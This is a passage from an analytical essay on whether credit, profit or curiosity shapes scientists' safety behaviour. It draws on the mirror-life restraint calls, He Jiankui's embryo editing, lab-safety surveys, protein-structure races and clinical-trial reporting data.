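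The warning has had its clearest effect on funding. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has refused to fund the creation of mirror organisms, according to Particle News' *Scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning*, and The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have taken a similar position. After the anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research showed convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. More than 150 experts discussed the subject in Paris that June, and others met in Manchester and at the US National Academies. Two contributors to Think Global Health knew of no scientist who still had mirror life as a long-term goal. Nobody inspects laboratories for this work, but few laboratories could get far with it without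 a large grant.

Lawmaking has been slower. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments, which could prepare the way for stronger action by governments. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advised American officials to start work on legislation and treaties early because both take so long. The United Nations' scientific advisory board warned in March 2026 that the ability to make mirror life was growing. In July, a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention and legal limits on the sale of mirror DNA were still proposals.

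### The 2015 calls against editing embryos

By 2015 companies were developing treatments that edit DNA in a patient's somatic cells (cells other than eggs and sperm), so the patient's children do not inherit the edits. CRISPR, a tool that makes it much easier to change DNA at a chosen point, could also work on embryos, and rumours spread that someone had tried this.

In a March 2015 *Nature* article, Edward Lanphier, Fyodor Urnov and three colleagues asked scientists to agree not to modify the DNA of human reproductive cells. They thought the effects on future generations were unpredictable, and feared that a public outcry "could hinder a promising area of therapeutic development", meaning genetic changes that patients' children would not inherit. All five worked in that area. Lanphier ran Sangamo BioSciences, a gene-editing company where Urnov was a senior scientist. Lanphier also chaired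 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group that later called for a voluntary moratorium.

The organisers of an international summit took a less strict position later that year. They said that clinical use would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed to it. They did not say who would decide when either condition had been met.

### He Jiankui

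He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019) describes him as "little known outside the country" when he met the first two couples in June 2017. The fathers had HIV, and he tried to make the children resistant by disabling CCR5, a gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. The editing was medically unnecessary because washing the father's sperm before fertilisation already prevents infection, and his team did that too.

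*Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gives a fuller account of He Jiankui's experiment. Chinese investigators found that he had forged ethical review papers and recruited eight couples. Neither twin had the exact change he wanted, and the editing altered other parts of their DNA. A third child was born later. Only weeks before he began, he had written that going ahead without resolving the safety issues would be "extremely irresponsible".

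In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) reports the court's finding that he and two colleagues had acted "in the pursuit of personal fame and gain". The verdict is some evidence of his motives, but Xinhua is a state news agency, and Chinese authorities had an interest in blaming three individuals.

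There is good evidence that fame was one of He Jiankui's motives. He liked to talk of "world's firsts", and had boasted on state television that his gene-sequencing machine had shocked the world. This motive is hard to separate from national prestige, because the government rewarded scientists who overtook the West and had selected him for a leading talent programme. The *People's Daily Online* celebrated the births as a historical breakthrough, then deleted the story when foreign scientists condemned the experiment. Chen and colleagues suggest that he may have expected the sort of acclaim he was used to.

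Chen and colleagues write that he also owned six companies and held significant shares in seven, two of them in genetic testing. He hid these interests from the couples and declared no competing interests in a journal article. Chen and colleagues suggest that HIV resistance makes more sense as a popular first demonstration of a new service than as a treatment. This is plausible, but there is no public evidence that he planned to sell embryo editing, and *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment* notes that crucial details of his financial connections remain unclear.

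Curiosity is the weakest explanation for the births of the gene-edited babies, because a researcher who only wanted to know whether CRISPR could make the intended change could have edited embryos in a dish and stopped there. The desire to be first explains why He Jiankui went further. The 2015 calls for restraint may even have made it easier to be first, since more careful scientists had stopped trying.

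Scientists in several countries knew about He Jiankui's experiment and did not make it public. Chen and colleagues think earlier disclosure might have prevented at least one of the pregnancies. Most of the scientists who knew took no part in the work, so neither money nor curiosity explains their silence. More likely they treated what he told them as confidential, did not want a reputation as troublemakers, and had no obvious body to report it to.

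### The moratorium proposals of 2019 and 2025

In March 2019, eighteen researchers from seven countries, including the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, called for a global moratorium on all clinical uses of heritable editing. They suggested that it last about five years, according to Science News' *Geneticists push for a 5-year global ban on gene-edited babies*. MIT Technology Review reported that the NIH supported the proposal. The 2015 article in *Nature* had opposed even laboratory research on editing embryos, but the 2019 proposal would have let scientists edit embryos that nobody meant to implant.

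On 27 May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy, and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable genome editing. The Alliance had more than 400 members, including biotechnology companies, universities and patient groups. Its *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) lists the three organisations' demands: stronger legal bans, no academic or financial rewards for researchers who did unsanctioned work, and restrictions on access to the necessary equipment and materials.

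They argued that heritable editing was unsafe and medically unnecessary, and that society had not agreed to it. They also warned that moving too early could damage the credibility of genomic medicine. Many patients and politicians may not distinguish between editing an embryo and editing a sick adult's blood cells, so one badly harmed child could frighten patients away from trials and lead to laws that cover both. A company that sells only somatic treatments would suffer too, despite earning nothing from embryo editing. It loses nothing by supporting a ban, whereas a DNA supplier that screens orders to protect its reputation has to turn away some customers.

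An industry might also want a ban to keep out a competitor. A child whose parents had removed sickle cell disease from the embryo would never need a gene therapy for it. David Barrett, chief executive of the American society, said there was no compelling need for heritable editing when doctors had "effective, proven tools including gene therapy". Many of the Alliance's members develop such tools. No document shows that fear of competition motivated the three organisations, and their safety objections would be just as sound if it had. The Alliance had been making much the same case since 2015, long before any embryo-editing company was a plausible rival.

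### The embryo-editing start-ups

Three such companies came to public attention within months of the 2025 call. Their founders presented caution as timidity. Lucas Harrington of Preventive told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2025), that people had been "burying our head in the sand" because the subject was too controversial. Chase Denecke of Bootstrap Bio said his company could speed up the technology and broaden people's idea of what biotechnology was good for.

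Two of the three companies soon closed. Bootstrap Bio stopped work in late 2025. Manhattan Genomics lasted about four months, according to WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*, and its co-founder Cathy Tie said she had returned investors' money. In the part of the article reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, the companies attributed their closures to money problems and internal conflict. The moratorium call may have made it harder to raise money, but neither company is reported to have closed because of it. Tie then founded Origin Genomics, hoping to go faster. In September 2026, Stein described it as still testing its technology on cells (*This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies*).

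Preventive has raised about $30 million from investors including Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. Harrington says the company will not try to produce a baby until research shows the technology is safe. A journalist told KQED that company executives had privately spoken of a couple interested in taking part, but Harrington says this is inaccurate. His promise to wait is hard to test because federal law already prevents the US drug regulator from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Particle News' *Altman and Armstrong back embryo editing startup Preventive as US clinical path remains closed* reports that the company plans to publish its results.

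In November 2025, the three organisations repeated their position on heritable human genome editing in response to what ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) called commercial efforts to normalise the practice. The Alliance's chief executive and a co-author restated it in August 2026. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) stressed the risks of unintended genetic changes and greater inequality.

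### Timing, money and who bore the cost

| | Mirror life | Heritable genome editing |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of the first major call for restraint described here | At least ten years before anyone could build it | Three years before the first births |
| Money in the goal itself | Research grants | Start-up investment and possible fees from parents |
| Money in related work | Drugs made from mirror molecules | Treatments that edit somatic cells |
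| Who gives something up | Some of those asking, and anyone who shared their goal | Mostly other people: start-ups, some researchers and some would-be parents |

Adamala and Kay gave up something they had wanted, but it was distant and brought them no income. Lanphier and the Alliance's members asked for restraint on work that was nearly possible, but they had no plans to do it themselves. Neither group had to give up a valuable opportunity within reach. He Jiankui and the start-up founders had one, or thought they did, and none of them is known to have given it up because other scientists asked.

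The two technologies also put different people at risk. Mirror bacteria could harm anyone, including the scientist who made them, whereas the main risks of embryo editing fall on a child who has no say and on that child's descendants. A researcher or founder can therefore risk editing an embryo without being in any physical danger.

Both sides of the dispute over embryo editing had commercial interests. Sangamo and Preventive both needed investors, and both worked on editing genes to treat or prevent disease. Sangamo's chief executive wanted embryo editing to stop, while Preventive's founder wanted to develop it, a difference that follows from what each company hoped to sell.

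## Surveys of safety behaviour in university and company laboratories

The cases so far involve a few famous projects and some unusual people. Surveys cover ordinary scientists, and some compare universities with companies. But these comparisons use sector as a stand-in for motive, and none of the surveys described here relates scientists' safety behaviour to their reasons for doing research.

### Changing work over fears of misuse

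Between August and October 2007, the National Research Council, which advises the US government, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) invited 10,000 AAAS members in the life sciences to answer an online questionnaire about bioterrorism. They received 1,570 completed questionnaires and 384 partial ones. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* reports that 260 of the 1,744 people who answered one question (15%) said they had changed how they did or managed research because someone might deliberately misuse it to help a bioterrorist.

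Most members of the committee behind the survey had expected fewer scientists to have taken action, and so had other specialists. In an informal show of hands at a 2008 biosecurity meeting in Budapest, 43 of 59 people guessed that fewer than ten American life scientists had taken any action to protect such research.

The most common change was limiting conversations about their research, which 9% had done. Four percent had decided against working with particular people, 4% had dropped a project or experiment, and 3% had left a research area. Only 2% had altered a manuscript, and 1% had decided not to submit one. These scientists therefore declined work and withheld details mostly before any journal could have noticed. The survey's list of changes did not include pausing work or reporting a hazard.

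Some of these changes may not have made anyone safer. A scientist who stops discussing an experiment may keep a dangerous method from spreading, but also gives colleagues no chance to point out a hazard. The committee was disturbed by a few comments hostile to foreign scientists, so some refusals to collaborate may have been based more on nationality than on evidence of a threat.

Of the 204 company scientists, 19% had changed their work, compared with 12% of the 1,002 academics and 21% of the 121 government scientists. If commercial employment made scientists careless about misuse, we would expect the company figure to be the lowest.

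### How much exposure explains

Company scientists may simply have had more to worry about. Scientists who called their current research dual-use had made a change in 38% of cases, compared with 11% of other scientists. In industry 26% called their research dual-use, but in academia only 13% did. Suppose that sector made no difference, and that 38% of people with dual-use research and 11% of everyone else changed their work wherever they were employed. The expected figures would be

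company: 0.26 × 38% + 0.74 × 11% ≈ 18.0%

university: 0.13 × 38% + 0.87 × 11% ≈ 14.5%

The predicted gap was 3.5 percentage points and the actual gap was 7, so exposure explains about half of it. The same calculation for government scientists gave 19.4%, close to the actual 21%.

This result depends on how we measure exposure. The survey also asked about two narrower kinds of research. One was experiments in seven categories that a federal advisory board drew up, such as making a microbe more transmissible or more resistant to treatment. The other was any past research with "select agents", the dangerous microbes and toxins that the US government regulates.

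| | University | Company | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called their current research dual-use | 13% | 26% | 31% |
| Were doing experiments in the seven categories | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Had ever worked with select agents | 27% | 26% | 39% |
| Expected to have changed their work, from the first row | 14.5% | 18.0% | 19.4% |
| Had changed their work | 12% | 19% | 21% |

University and company scientists were about equally exposed by either of the more specific measures, so exposure would explain none of the gap between them. Company scientists may have been quicker to see how someone could misuse similar research. In that case, the "exposure" in the calculation is partly awareness, which is closer to what we are trying to explain. But they may also have been doing risky work that the seven categories leave out. The National Academies suggest that some pharmaceutical and agricultural research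 could help an attacker formulate or spread an agent, even if it doesn't make the agent itself more harmful.

People's labels for their own research are unreliable. Of the 82 scientists who said that their work fell into one of the seven categories, 30% did not consider it dual-use. Someone who had abandoned a dangerous project could also truthfully say that their current research had no dual-use potential, and the calculation would then count them as having changed their work without being exposed.

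The gap could also be partly due to chance. If the scientists who answered were a random sample, the true difference between companies and universities would probably be between 1 and 13 percentage points. The 3.5 points that remain after adjusting for exposure could easily be due to chance.

The scientists who answered were probably not a random sample. Only 16% of those invited finished the questionnaire, and AAAS had removed the names to protect their privacy, so nobody could check how respondents differed from the rest. A quarter said they had worked with select agents at some time, although the committee estimated that fewer than 10% of working American life scientists could legally do so. Some would have done this work before registration became compulsory, and others may have used exempt amounts of a toxin. But people who handle dangerous agents may also have been more willing to answer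 questions about them. The National Academies recommend using the results to generate hypotheses, and we should use a seven-point difference from 2007 the same way.

### University researchers and their own standards

In *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) analysed a more recent survey, conducted in early 2022, that asked academics to judge themselves. (Relman had objected to the publication of the horsepox method.) They used answers from 127 researchers at one American university, all of whom altered DNA or RNA in living organisms, cells or viruses. Most respondents were randomly assigned questions about one of three risks: laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse of biological material, or the release of information that could help someone cause harm.

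Each person said how often a typical scientist in their field should consider the risk, and how often they considered it themselves. For the three risks combined, 17 of 84 people considered the risk at least as often as they thought a typical scientist should. The share was higher among professors (8 of 19) than among students, postdoctoral researchers and staff (9 of 65). Of the three risks, deliberate misuse had the lowest share, at 2 of 31.

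Indifference does not explain this very well, since 71% of those asked about accidents at least slightly agreed that they had an unofficial responsibility to consider them, as did 82% of those asked about misuse and 93% of those asked about dangerous information. Their training had mainly covered accidents, which 70% had been taught about, compared with 13% for misuse and 7% for dangerous information. Most thought that their laboratory could do little or no harm. They may have been right, since nearly all of them worked at the lower levels of containment, but few had been taught how to recognise the less obvious dangers.

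Most of the researchers also said that career pressures discouraged life scientists from considering risks, and only seven said that the pressures encouraged it. An academic career depends heavily on publications, so these pressures probably have more to do with credit than with profit. This weakens any argument that keeping companies out of research would free scientists from harmful incentives. However, the survey asked how career pressures affect life scientists in general, not what had driven the researchers' own decisions. Someone who seldom thinks about risk may also find it comfortable to blame the system.

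Answers about timing also fit the priority motive. On a scale from 1 (no burden) to 5 (a great deal), respondents rated the burden of dealing with dangerous information at 2.4 while designing a study and 3.3 while writing it up. By the write-up, the experiment is finished and the credit is close, so a scientist has the most to lose by holding something back. The difference could also arise because a plan is easier to change than a completed project.

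These figures are rough because only 33 to 37 people answered about each risk. People also differ in what they mean by considering a risk, so someone with high standards can fall short of them and still be more careful than someone who meets low ones. Greene and colleagues surveyed no companies, so their results don't show whether industrial scientists would have done better.

### Lab coats, risk forms and supervisors

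Everyday laboratory safety allows a more direct comparison between sectors. It became a prominent issue after Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), died in January 2009. A chemical that ignites in air had spilled and set fire to her clothes, and she was not wearing a lab coat. *Rank Has Its Privileges* (Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey, 2022) recounts that university inspectors had told the head of the laboratory two months before the accident that people there were not wearing lab coats, but nobody corrected the problem.

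UCLA's Center for Laboratory Safety, set up in 2011, commissioned an international survey in 2012, in which about 2,400 scientists took part. About 86% believed that their laboratories were safe, yet just under half had been injured at work, according to Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks*. The injuries ranged from animal bites to inhaling chemicals.

Imke Schröder and colleagues at UCLA later analysed the American answers, from 991 people in academic laboratories, 133 in government and 120 in industry. *A review and critique of academic lab safety research* (Ménard and Trant, 2020) reports the figures on protective clothing.

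| | University | Company | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used their organisation's risk assessment forms | 18% | 43% | 51% |
| Consistently wore a lab coat | 66% | 87% | 73% |
| Consistently wore eye protection | 61% | 83% | 76% |

The figures for risk forms come from the abstract of the UCLA analysis. Ménard and Trant give 36% for government instead of 51%, which would put government behind industry but still well ahead of academia. People may think about risks without filling in a form, so the first row may make academics look more careless than they were. The differences in protective clothing are harder to dismiss, although people may exaggerate how often they wear goggles because they know they should.

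Academic laboratories may well be more dangerous than company ones, but nobody has the figures to say by how much. Executives from Dow, Corning and DuPont claimed in a letter, quoted by the trade magazine Lab Manager, that official statistics showed researchers were 11 times more likely to be hurt in an academic laboratory than in an industrial one. That claim is doubtful, because Ménard and Trant found no comprehensive data on accidents in academic laboratories, and the federal workplace safety agency that the executives cited does not cover every university or everyone who works in one.

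In the UCLA analysis, 72% of junior academics who said that their supervisors did not actively support safety reported having seen or suffered three or more major injuries. The figure was 36% among those whose supervisors actively checked that people were working safely. *Survey results link role of principal investigators to lab safety* (2015), UCLA's own account, quotes Schröder's caution that the relationship was "not necessarily causal". For example, a junior researcher who has seen several bad accidents may conclude that the supervisor does not care.

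The 72% and 36% also look too high to describe all junior researchers, since only 30% of scientists in the international survey had witnessed an injury that needed a medical professional's attention. They may be shares of a smaller group, such as people who had reported at least one major injury. The twofold difference is still worth taking seriously, but the figures don't show that a third of juniors in well-run academic laboratories see three major injuries.

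### Rules and supervision compared with motive

Government scientists are a useful comparison because their employers have no product to rush to market and no profits to protect. Like company scientists, they were more likely than academics to have changed their work over fears of misuse, to use risk forms and to wear protective equipment. This kind of caution therefore does not require commercial motives. Government and company laboratories both have managers who can tell scientists what to do, whereas professors run academic laboratories with a good deal of independence.

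Ezenwa, Talpade and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Improved Safety Culture in Academic and Industrial Chemical Laboratories*, mention differences in organisation, funding, labour relations and hiring as possible reasons for the gap between sectors. Staff turnover may be another. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia* points out that a laboratory loses safety knowledge when experienced people keep leaving. A new doctoral student may love chemistry no more than an industrial chemist does, but is more likely to learn from someone who arrived two years earlier.

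An interview study, *Risk Perceptions and Safety Cultures in the Handling of Nanomaterials*, also found that management mattered in both sectors. Academics blamed poor compliance partly on managers' lack of attention to safety. In one company, people used protective equipment more after a new factory manager started reminding them. But some industrial managers did not think the work was hazardous, and employees who tried to improve safety there found that others saw them as holding up progress.

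The best evidence on rule-following comes from inspection records, which do not rely on self-reports. Basbug and colleagues studied 236 laboratories at one American research university, where inspectors recorded 5,057 violations between 2006 and 2010. These ranged from untidiness to badly managed chemical waste and missing safety glasses. Because the laboratories shared a university and an inspection system, differences between sectors cannot explain the results.

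Better-funded laboratories had more violations, even after the researchers accounted for laboratory size, department and number of publications. The researchers also followed the same laboratories from year to year, and estimated that a laboratory in the top 5% for funding had 5.6 more violations than it would have had with funding below the median. The average number of violations was 6.6. A simpler version of this test, which used the amount of funding instead of a laboratory's rank, gave a weaker result that could more easily have arisen by chance.

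Basbug and colleagues attribute the pattern to power, because scientists who bring in a lot of money can get away with ignoring a safety officer. One professor explained repeated violations by saying, "I didn't think they were important." Another possible reason is that more money pays for more experiments and equipment, which gives inspectors more to find. Adjusting for the number of publications and people only partly corrects for this. Under either explanation, a research grant is not personal income, so the finding is not evidence that greedy scientists are careless.

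The university could still make these professors comply. After repeated failures, it sent a letter threatening to stop work in the laboratory and notify any federal agencies that funded it, and this always worked. Basbug and colleagues found no record of the university ever closing a laboratory for safety violations, though it had done so for financial misconduct and scientific fraud. The letter made it riskier for the professors to ignore the inspectors, but presumably didn't change how much they enjoyed science.

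Rules can also affect what scientists choose to study. The National Academies describe an earlier survey in which all 28 scientists who answered had dropped at least one project involving a select agent because of new security regulations. They may have been worried about misuse, but paperwork and the fear of breaking the law would have been reason enough. Anyone judging a scientist's conscientiousness from such choices needs to know which motive was stronger, though a regulator who wants less of a certain kind of research does not.

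On this evidence, supervision and credible penalties explain everyday safety behaviour better than curiosity or commercial interest does. But motive has not been tested fairly, because these studies measured supervision, funding and violations without matching individual scientists' motives to their safety records. Motives could also act through supervision, since a professor who cares mainly about being first may spend less time checking on students. The National Research Council's *Safe Science* (2014) lists pressure for scientific productivity and the influence of competitors among the factors that shape safety in academic laboratories.

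### From everyday safety to catastrophic risk

A laboratory's everyday habits affect the safety of people outside it when containment depends on workers following procedures, as in the anthrax and influenza incidents of 2014. Ménard and Trant argue that luck may be the main difference between a near miss and a major accident, and want universities to collect reports of both. In *From Survey to Action* (2026), a survey of 245 laboratory workers at one American university, only 68% said that their laboratory documented near misses. Although 52% described the risk of their laboratory's work as moderate or high, 96% called their laboratory safe.

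A long career without an accident is poor evidence about very rare disasters. Suppose that an activity kills one person for every 100 million hours of work, a rate of the kind that Ménard and Trant quote for the chemical process industries. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years puts in 80,000 hours, and the expected number of deaths in that time is

80,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.0008,

or fewer than one in a thousand careers. Nearly everyone would retire believing that their precautions had worked, including people who had taken none. A catastrophe that happened once in a century across a whole field would be harder still to learn about from experience.

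Everyday safety and catastrophic safety also protect different people, since goggles protect the wearer and withholding a dangerous method protects strangers. The researchers Greene and colleagues surveyed were much less likely to have been trained on misuse than on accidents, and they thought about misuse less often. A scientist who always wears a lab coat may therefore never have asked whether the experiment should be done. Although Fouchier's laboratory took precautions, his critics objected to his making the influenza virus.

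We should be particularly careful about assuming that companies with good everyday safety will also act responsibly when the stakes are higher. Goggles cost a company very little, and an employee losing an eye can cost it a great deal, so everyday caution is usually profitable. Stopping a promising product, or publishing a trial that makes it look dangerous, can cost the company far more, and often protects people outside it.

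## Rushed protein structures and unreported clinical trials

Surveys depend on what scientists are willing to say about themselves, but two public databases record some of what they did. The Protein Data Bank holds protein structures that laboratories have worked out, with scores for their quality, so it can show whether people take less care when they are racing for credit. ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government register, lists which organisations have made the results of their medical trials public, so it can show whether companies disclose less than universities when both have the same legal duty. Neither database measures catastrophic risk.

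### How Hill and Stein measured haste

Most structural biologists find a protein's shape by growing a crystal of it, firing X-rays at the crystal, and building a model of the atoms that fits the resulting pattern. A scientist can improve the model by spending extra months refining it or growing a better crystal. But under the priority rule, a rival who finishes in the meantime gets the larger share of the credit.

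Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 proteins whose structures nobody had submitted before. They measured four things about each one:

- Promise is the number of citations a structure could expect in its first three years, ranked against other structures. Hill and Stein predicted it from facts known in advance, such as the type of protein and how many papers already discussed it.
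- Competition is whether another team had already submitted a near-identical structure when the winning team's became public.
- Speed is the time between X-raying the crystal and submitting the structure, which leaves out the time spent growing the crystal.
- Quality combines three technical scores: how fine the detail in the X-ray data is, how well the model fits data held back for checking, and how many of the protein's bonds have implausible angles. The data bank calculates or checks these scores itself, so scientists cannot inflate them.

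The measure of promise is rough, because the predictions explain only about 18% of the variation in how highly cited the structures became.

Hill and Stein also built a model of how long a scientist will work on a project before publishing. In slightly different notation from theirs, a scientist who spends time *t* on a project expects credit worth

V × Q(t) × e^(−rt) × [w × c₁ + (1 − w) × c₂]

V is the project's promise, and Q(t) is the share of that promise achieved, which rises with time. e^(−rt) reduces the value of credit that arrives later. w is the chance of finishing first, and c₁ and c₂ are the shares of credit for finishing first and second. Extra time raises Q but lowers w, so a scientist who expects a rival will stop sooner. If c₁ and c₂ were equal, the rival would make no difference. The model also predicts that promising projects will attract more teams, so scientists will rush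 the most important work the most.

### Lower quality where the prize is larger

The data fit these predictions. Hill and Stein compared structures at the 90th percentile of promise with structures at the 10th. About 6% of the low-promise structures were in a race, and the share was 3.8 percentage points higher for the high-promise ones. Laboratories finished the high-promise structures about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

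When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same person, the quality gap was still about 0.5 standard deviations, although the difference in speed was no longer statistically clear. The same laboratory head did worse work on the proteins that others were more likely to want, so fixed traits such as greed or conscientiousness cannot explain the gap, as they might if careless scientists simply preferred famous proteins.

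Important proteins might also be harder to work out. Adjusting for a protein's size, a good guide to difficulty, shrank the quality gap by only a tenth. But size does not capture all of the difficulty, so Hill and Stein looked for scientists who worked on similar proteins with little reason to race.

Hill and Stein used structural genomics groups as a comparison. These groups, funded in the United States by the NIH, set out to cover as many kinds of protein as possible so that later structures would be easier to solve. They published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so they had much less to gain from being first. If quality fell only because promising proteins were harder to solve, it should have fallen just as steeply in these groups. The table, based on Hill and Stein's estimates, shows that it did not.

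| Change from a low-promise to a high-promise protein | University and company laboratories | Structural genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Time from X-rays to submission | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower |

Racing would account for the difference of 0.39 standard deviations, or 60% of the fall in quality at the other laboratories. Hill and Stein consider this a cautious estimate, because the structural genomics groups probably raced a little too. Quality was about the same in both sets of laboratories when the protein was unpromising, so the structural genomics groups were not simply better at the work. They did credit more people per structure, an average of 8.1 against 4.6, and the extra help may have mattered more for difficult proteins.

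The comparison does not completely separate credit from profit. Hill and Stein grouped university and company laboratories together, and a promising protein is often one that a drug could target. Human proteins, which have the most obvious medical uses, were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race than proteins from other species.

A survey experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of credit. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. They told some that a rival was very unlikely and others that one was very likely, and said nothing about money. Those who expected a rival planned to finish in 11 months, and the others in 17. Expecting a rival lowered an index of planned checks by only 3.4%, though plans to repeat key experiments and run additional ones fell somewhat more. The drop may be small because scientists dislike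 admitting that they would skip checks, or because they expect to work longer hours instead. More than 8,000 researchers across several fields gave broadly similar answers, though fewer than one in ten of those invited took part.

These findings are good evidence that a race for credit can make scientists less careful when no profit is at stake, but weaker evidence about curiosity. Hill and Stein infer from the slightly larger teams on promising proteins that scientists do not choose subjects purely out of interest. But a protein that many people have already written about is presumably interesting as well as prestigious.

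The lost quality matters to other researchers. About 35% of the structures from university and company laboratories lacked the detail that drug designers need. Later teams made up most of the shortfall, but they usually had to start again with a new crystal, and the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971, depending on which repeats they count and the price of each.

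A poor-quality protein structure wastes money, but another laboratory can replace it, whereas nobody can recall an escaped virus. A researcher who would rush a protein structure might still refuse to rush a containment procedure, particularly one that protects the people in the room. The protein data make it more plausible that rivalry makes researchers less careful in hazardous work, but they don't show that it does.

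Structural biologists once had an informal way of avoiding these races. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left that team to finish the structure. Like the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA, the custom held back rivals, so researchers lost little by waiting. It broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer, and scientists now tend to keep their targets secret.

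Rivals can also improve each other's work. Astronomers interviewed for *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy* (2018) linked competition for credit to premature publication and secrecy, but valued it when competing groups checked each other's results.

### Who reports trial results

Clinical trials allow a more direct comparison between companies and universities. Since 2007, American law has required many trials of drugs and medical devices to post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of finishing. The law exempts phase 1 trials, the earliest drug trials. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that the duty to report usually falls on the sponsor, the organisation that starts the trial and takes responsibility for it, but the sponsor can pass this duty to the lead researcher.

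*Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson et al., 2015) examined 13,327 trials that ended between 2008 and August 2012 and appeared to fall under the law. Only 13.4% had posted results within a year, and 38.3% had done so by September 2013. The first two rows of the table come from a news release by Duke Health, where the researchers worked.

| | Funded by companies | Funded by the NIH | Other academic or government funding |
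|---|---|---|---|
| Posted results within a year | 17% | 8.1% | 5.7% |
| Posted results within the five-year study period | 41.5% | 38.9% | 27.7% |
| Had no duty to report, judging by a sample | 45% | 6% | 9% |
| Highest possible compliance among the rest | 75% | 41% | 30% |

The last row is a rough calculation that assumes every trial with posted results was required to post them. The company figure, for example, is 41.5 ÷ 55. The true rates are probably lower, especially for companies, which had the most exempt trials. But companies had the highest rate even before any adjustment.

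Companies still had a better reporting record than universities after a 2017 rule clarified the law. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre, writing in *The Lancet* in 2020, found that 41% of 4,209 trials had reported results on time and 64% had reported them at all. The odds of compliance were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other sponsors outside the US government.

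In April 2026 the FDA, the US drug regulator, said that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by reporting rules had no results on the register. These figures, the latest official ones, do not compare types of sponsor. The FDA had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, some of whose trials had public funding. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Some probably do, but a count of missing results does not show how many were unfavourable. In *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*, Bruckner (2026) describes an academic study which found that half of medicine trials in Europe were breaking a new transparency law.

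Publicly funded trials sometimes have a higher reporting rate than those funded by companies. *Evaluation of Oncology Trial Results Reporting Over a 10-Year Period* found that 64.0% of NIH-funded cancer trials had reported results, compared with 55.8% of industry-funded trials. Trials with other academic or nonprofit funding had a lower rate than both.

Some trials with no results on a register have published them in a journal. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* traced 1,091 trials and found results on a register for 46% and journal articles for 69%. Within five years of finishing, 81% had reported results in some form. The wish for credit may explain why academics publish but neglect the register, since they get almost none for filling in a government form. Patients still lose information when results appear only in a journal, because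 results on the register are often more complete than those in the matching article.

### Legal duty, staff and penalties

Legal duty has a large effect on reporting by itself, so company scientists could report more often than academics without being more public-spirited. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* examined 811 trials of a class of diabetes drugs. Of the 124 trials covered by the American law, 88% had posted results, compared with 26% of the other 687. The two groups differed in other ways, but this gap is much larger than most of the gaps between companies and universities.

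Without a legal duty to report, universities may not post their trial results. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that about nine in ten of the universities' finished trials had no results on the American register in 2020. Only four of the 1,468 missing results were legally required, though all were due under WHO guidelines. The NIH's lead in cancer trials also fits this explanation, because it requires results from every trial it funds, including early ones that the law exempts.

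Staffing probably matters too. A large drug company runs many trials and can employ people to file the results, whereas a university may leave the task to a doctor running a single trial. In DeVito and colleagues' study, the odds of compliance were about 12 times as high for sponsors with many trials as for those with few, a much bigger difference than the one between companies and universities. According to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, only 35% of the academic organisations in an earlier survey, published in 2018, had a policy on reporting results. Organisations that supervise laboratory safety also do better at it.

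Fines are a weaker explanation. The Hospitalist reported in 2015 that a sponsor could be fined up to $10,000 a day or lose NIH funding, but that the government had not yet enforced either penalty. By then, companies were already ahead of universities in reporting results. A year's delay at the full rate would cost $3.65 million, which a large drug company could easily pay and most university departments could not. If fear of fines had been decisive, universities should have been more careful than companies.

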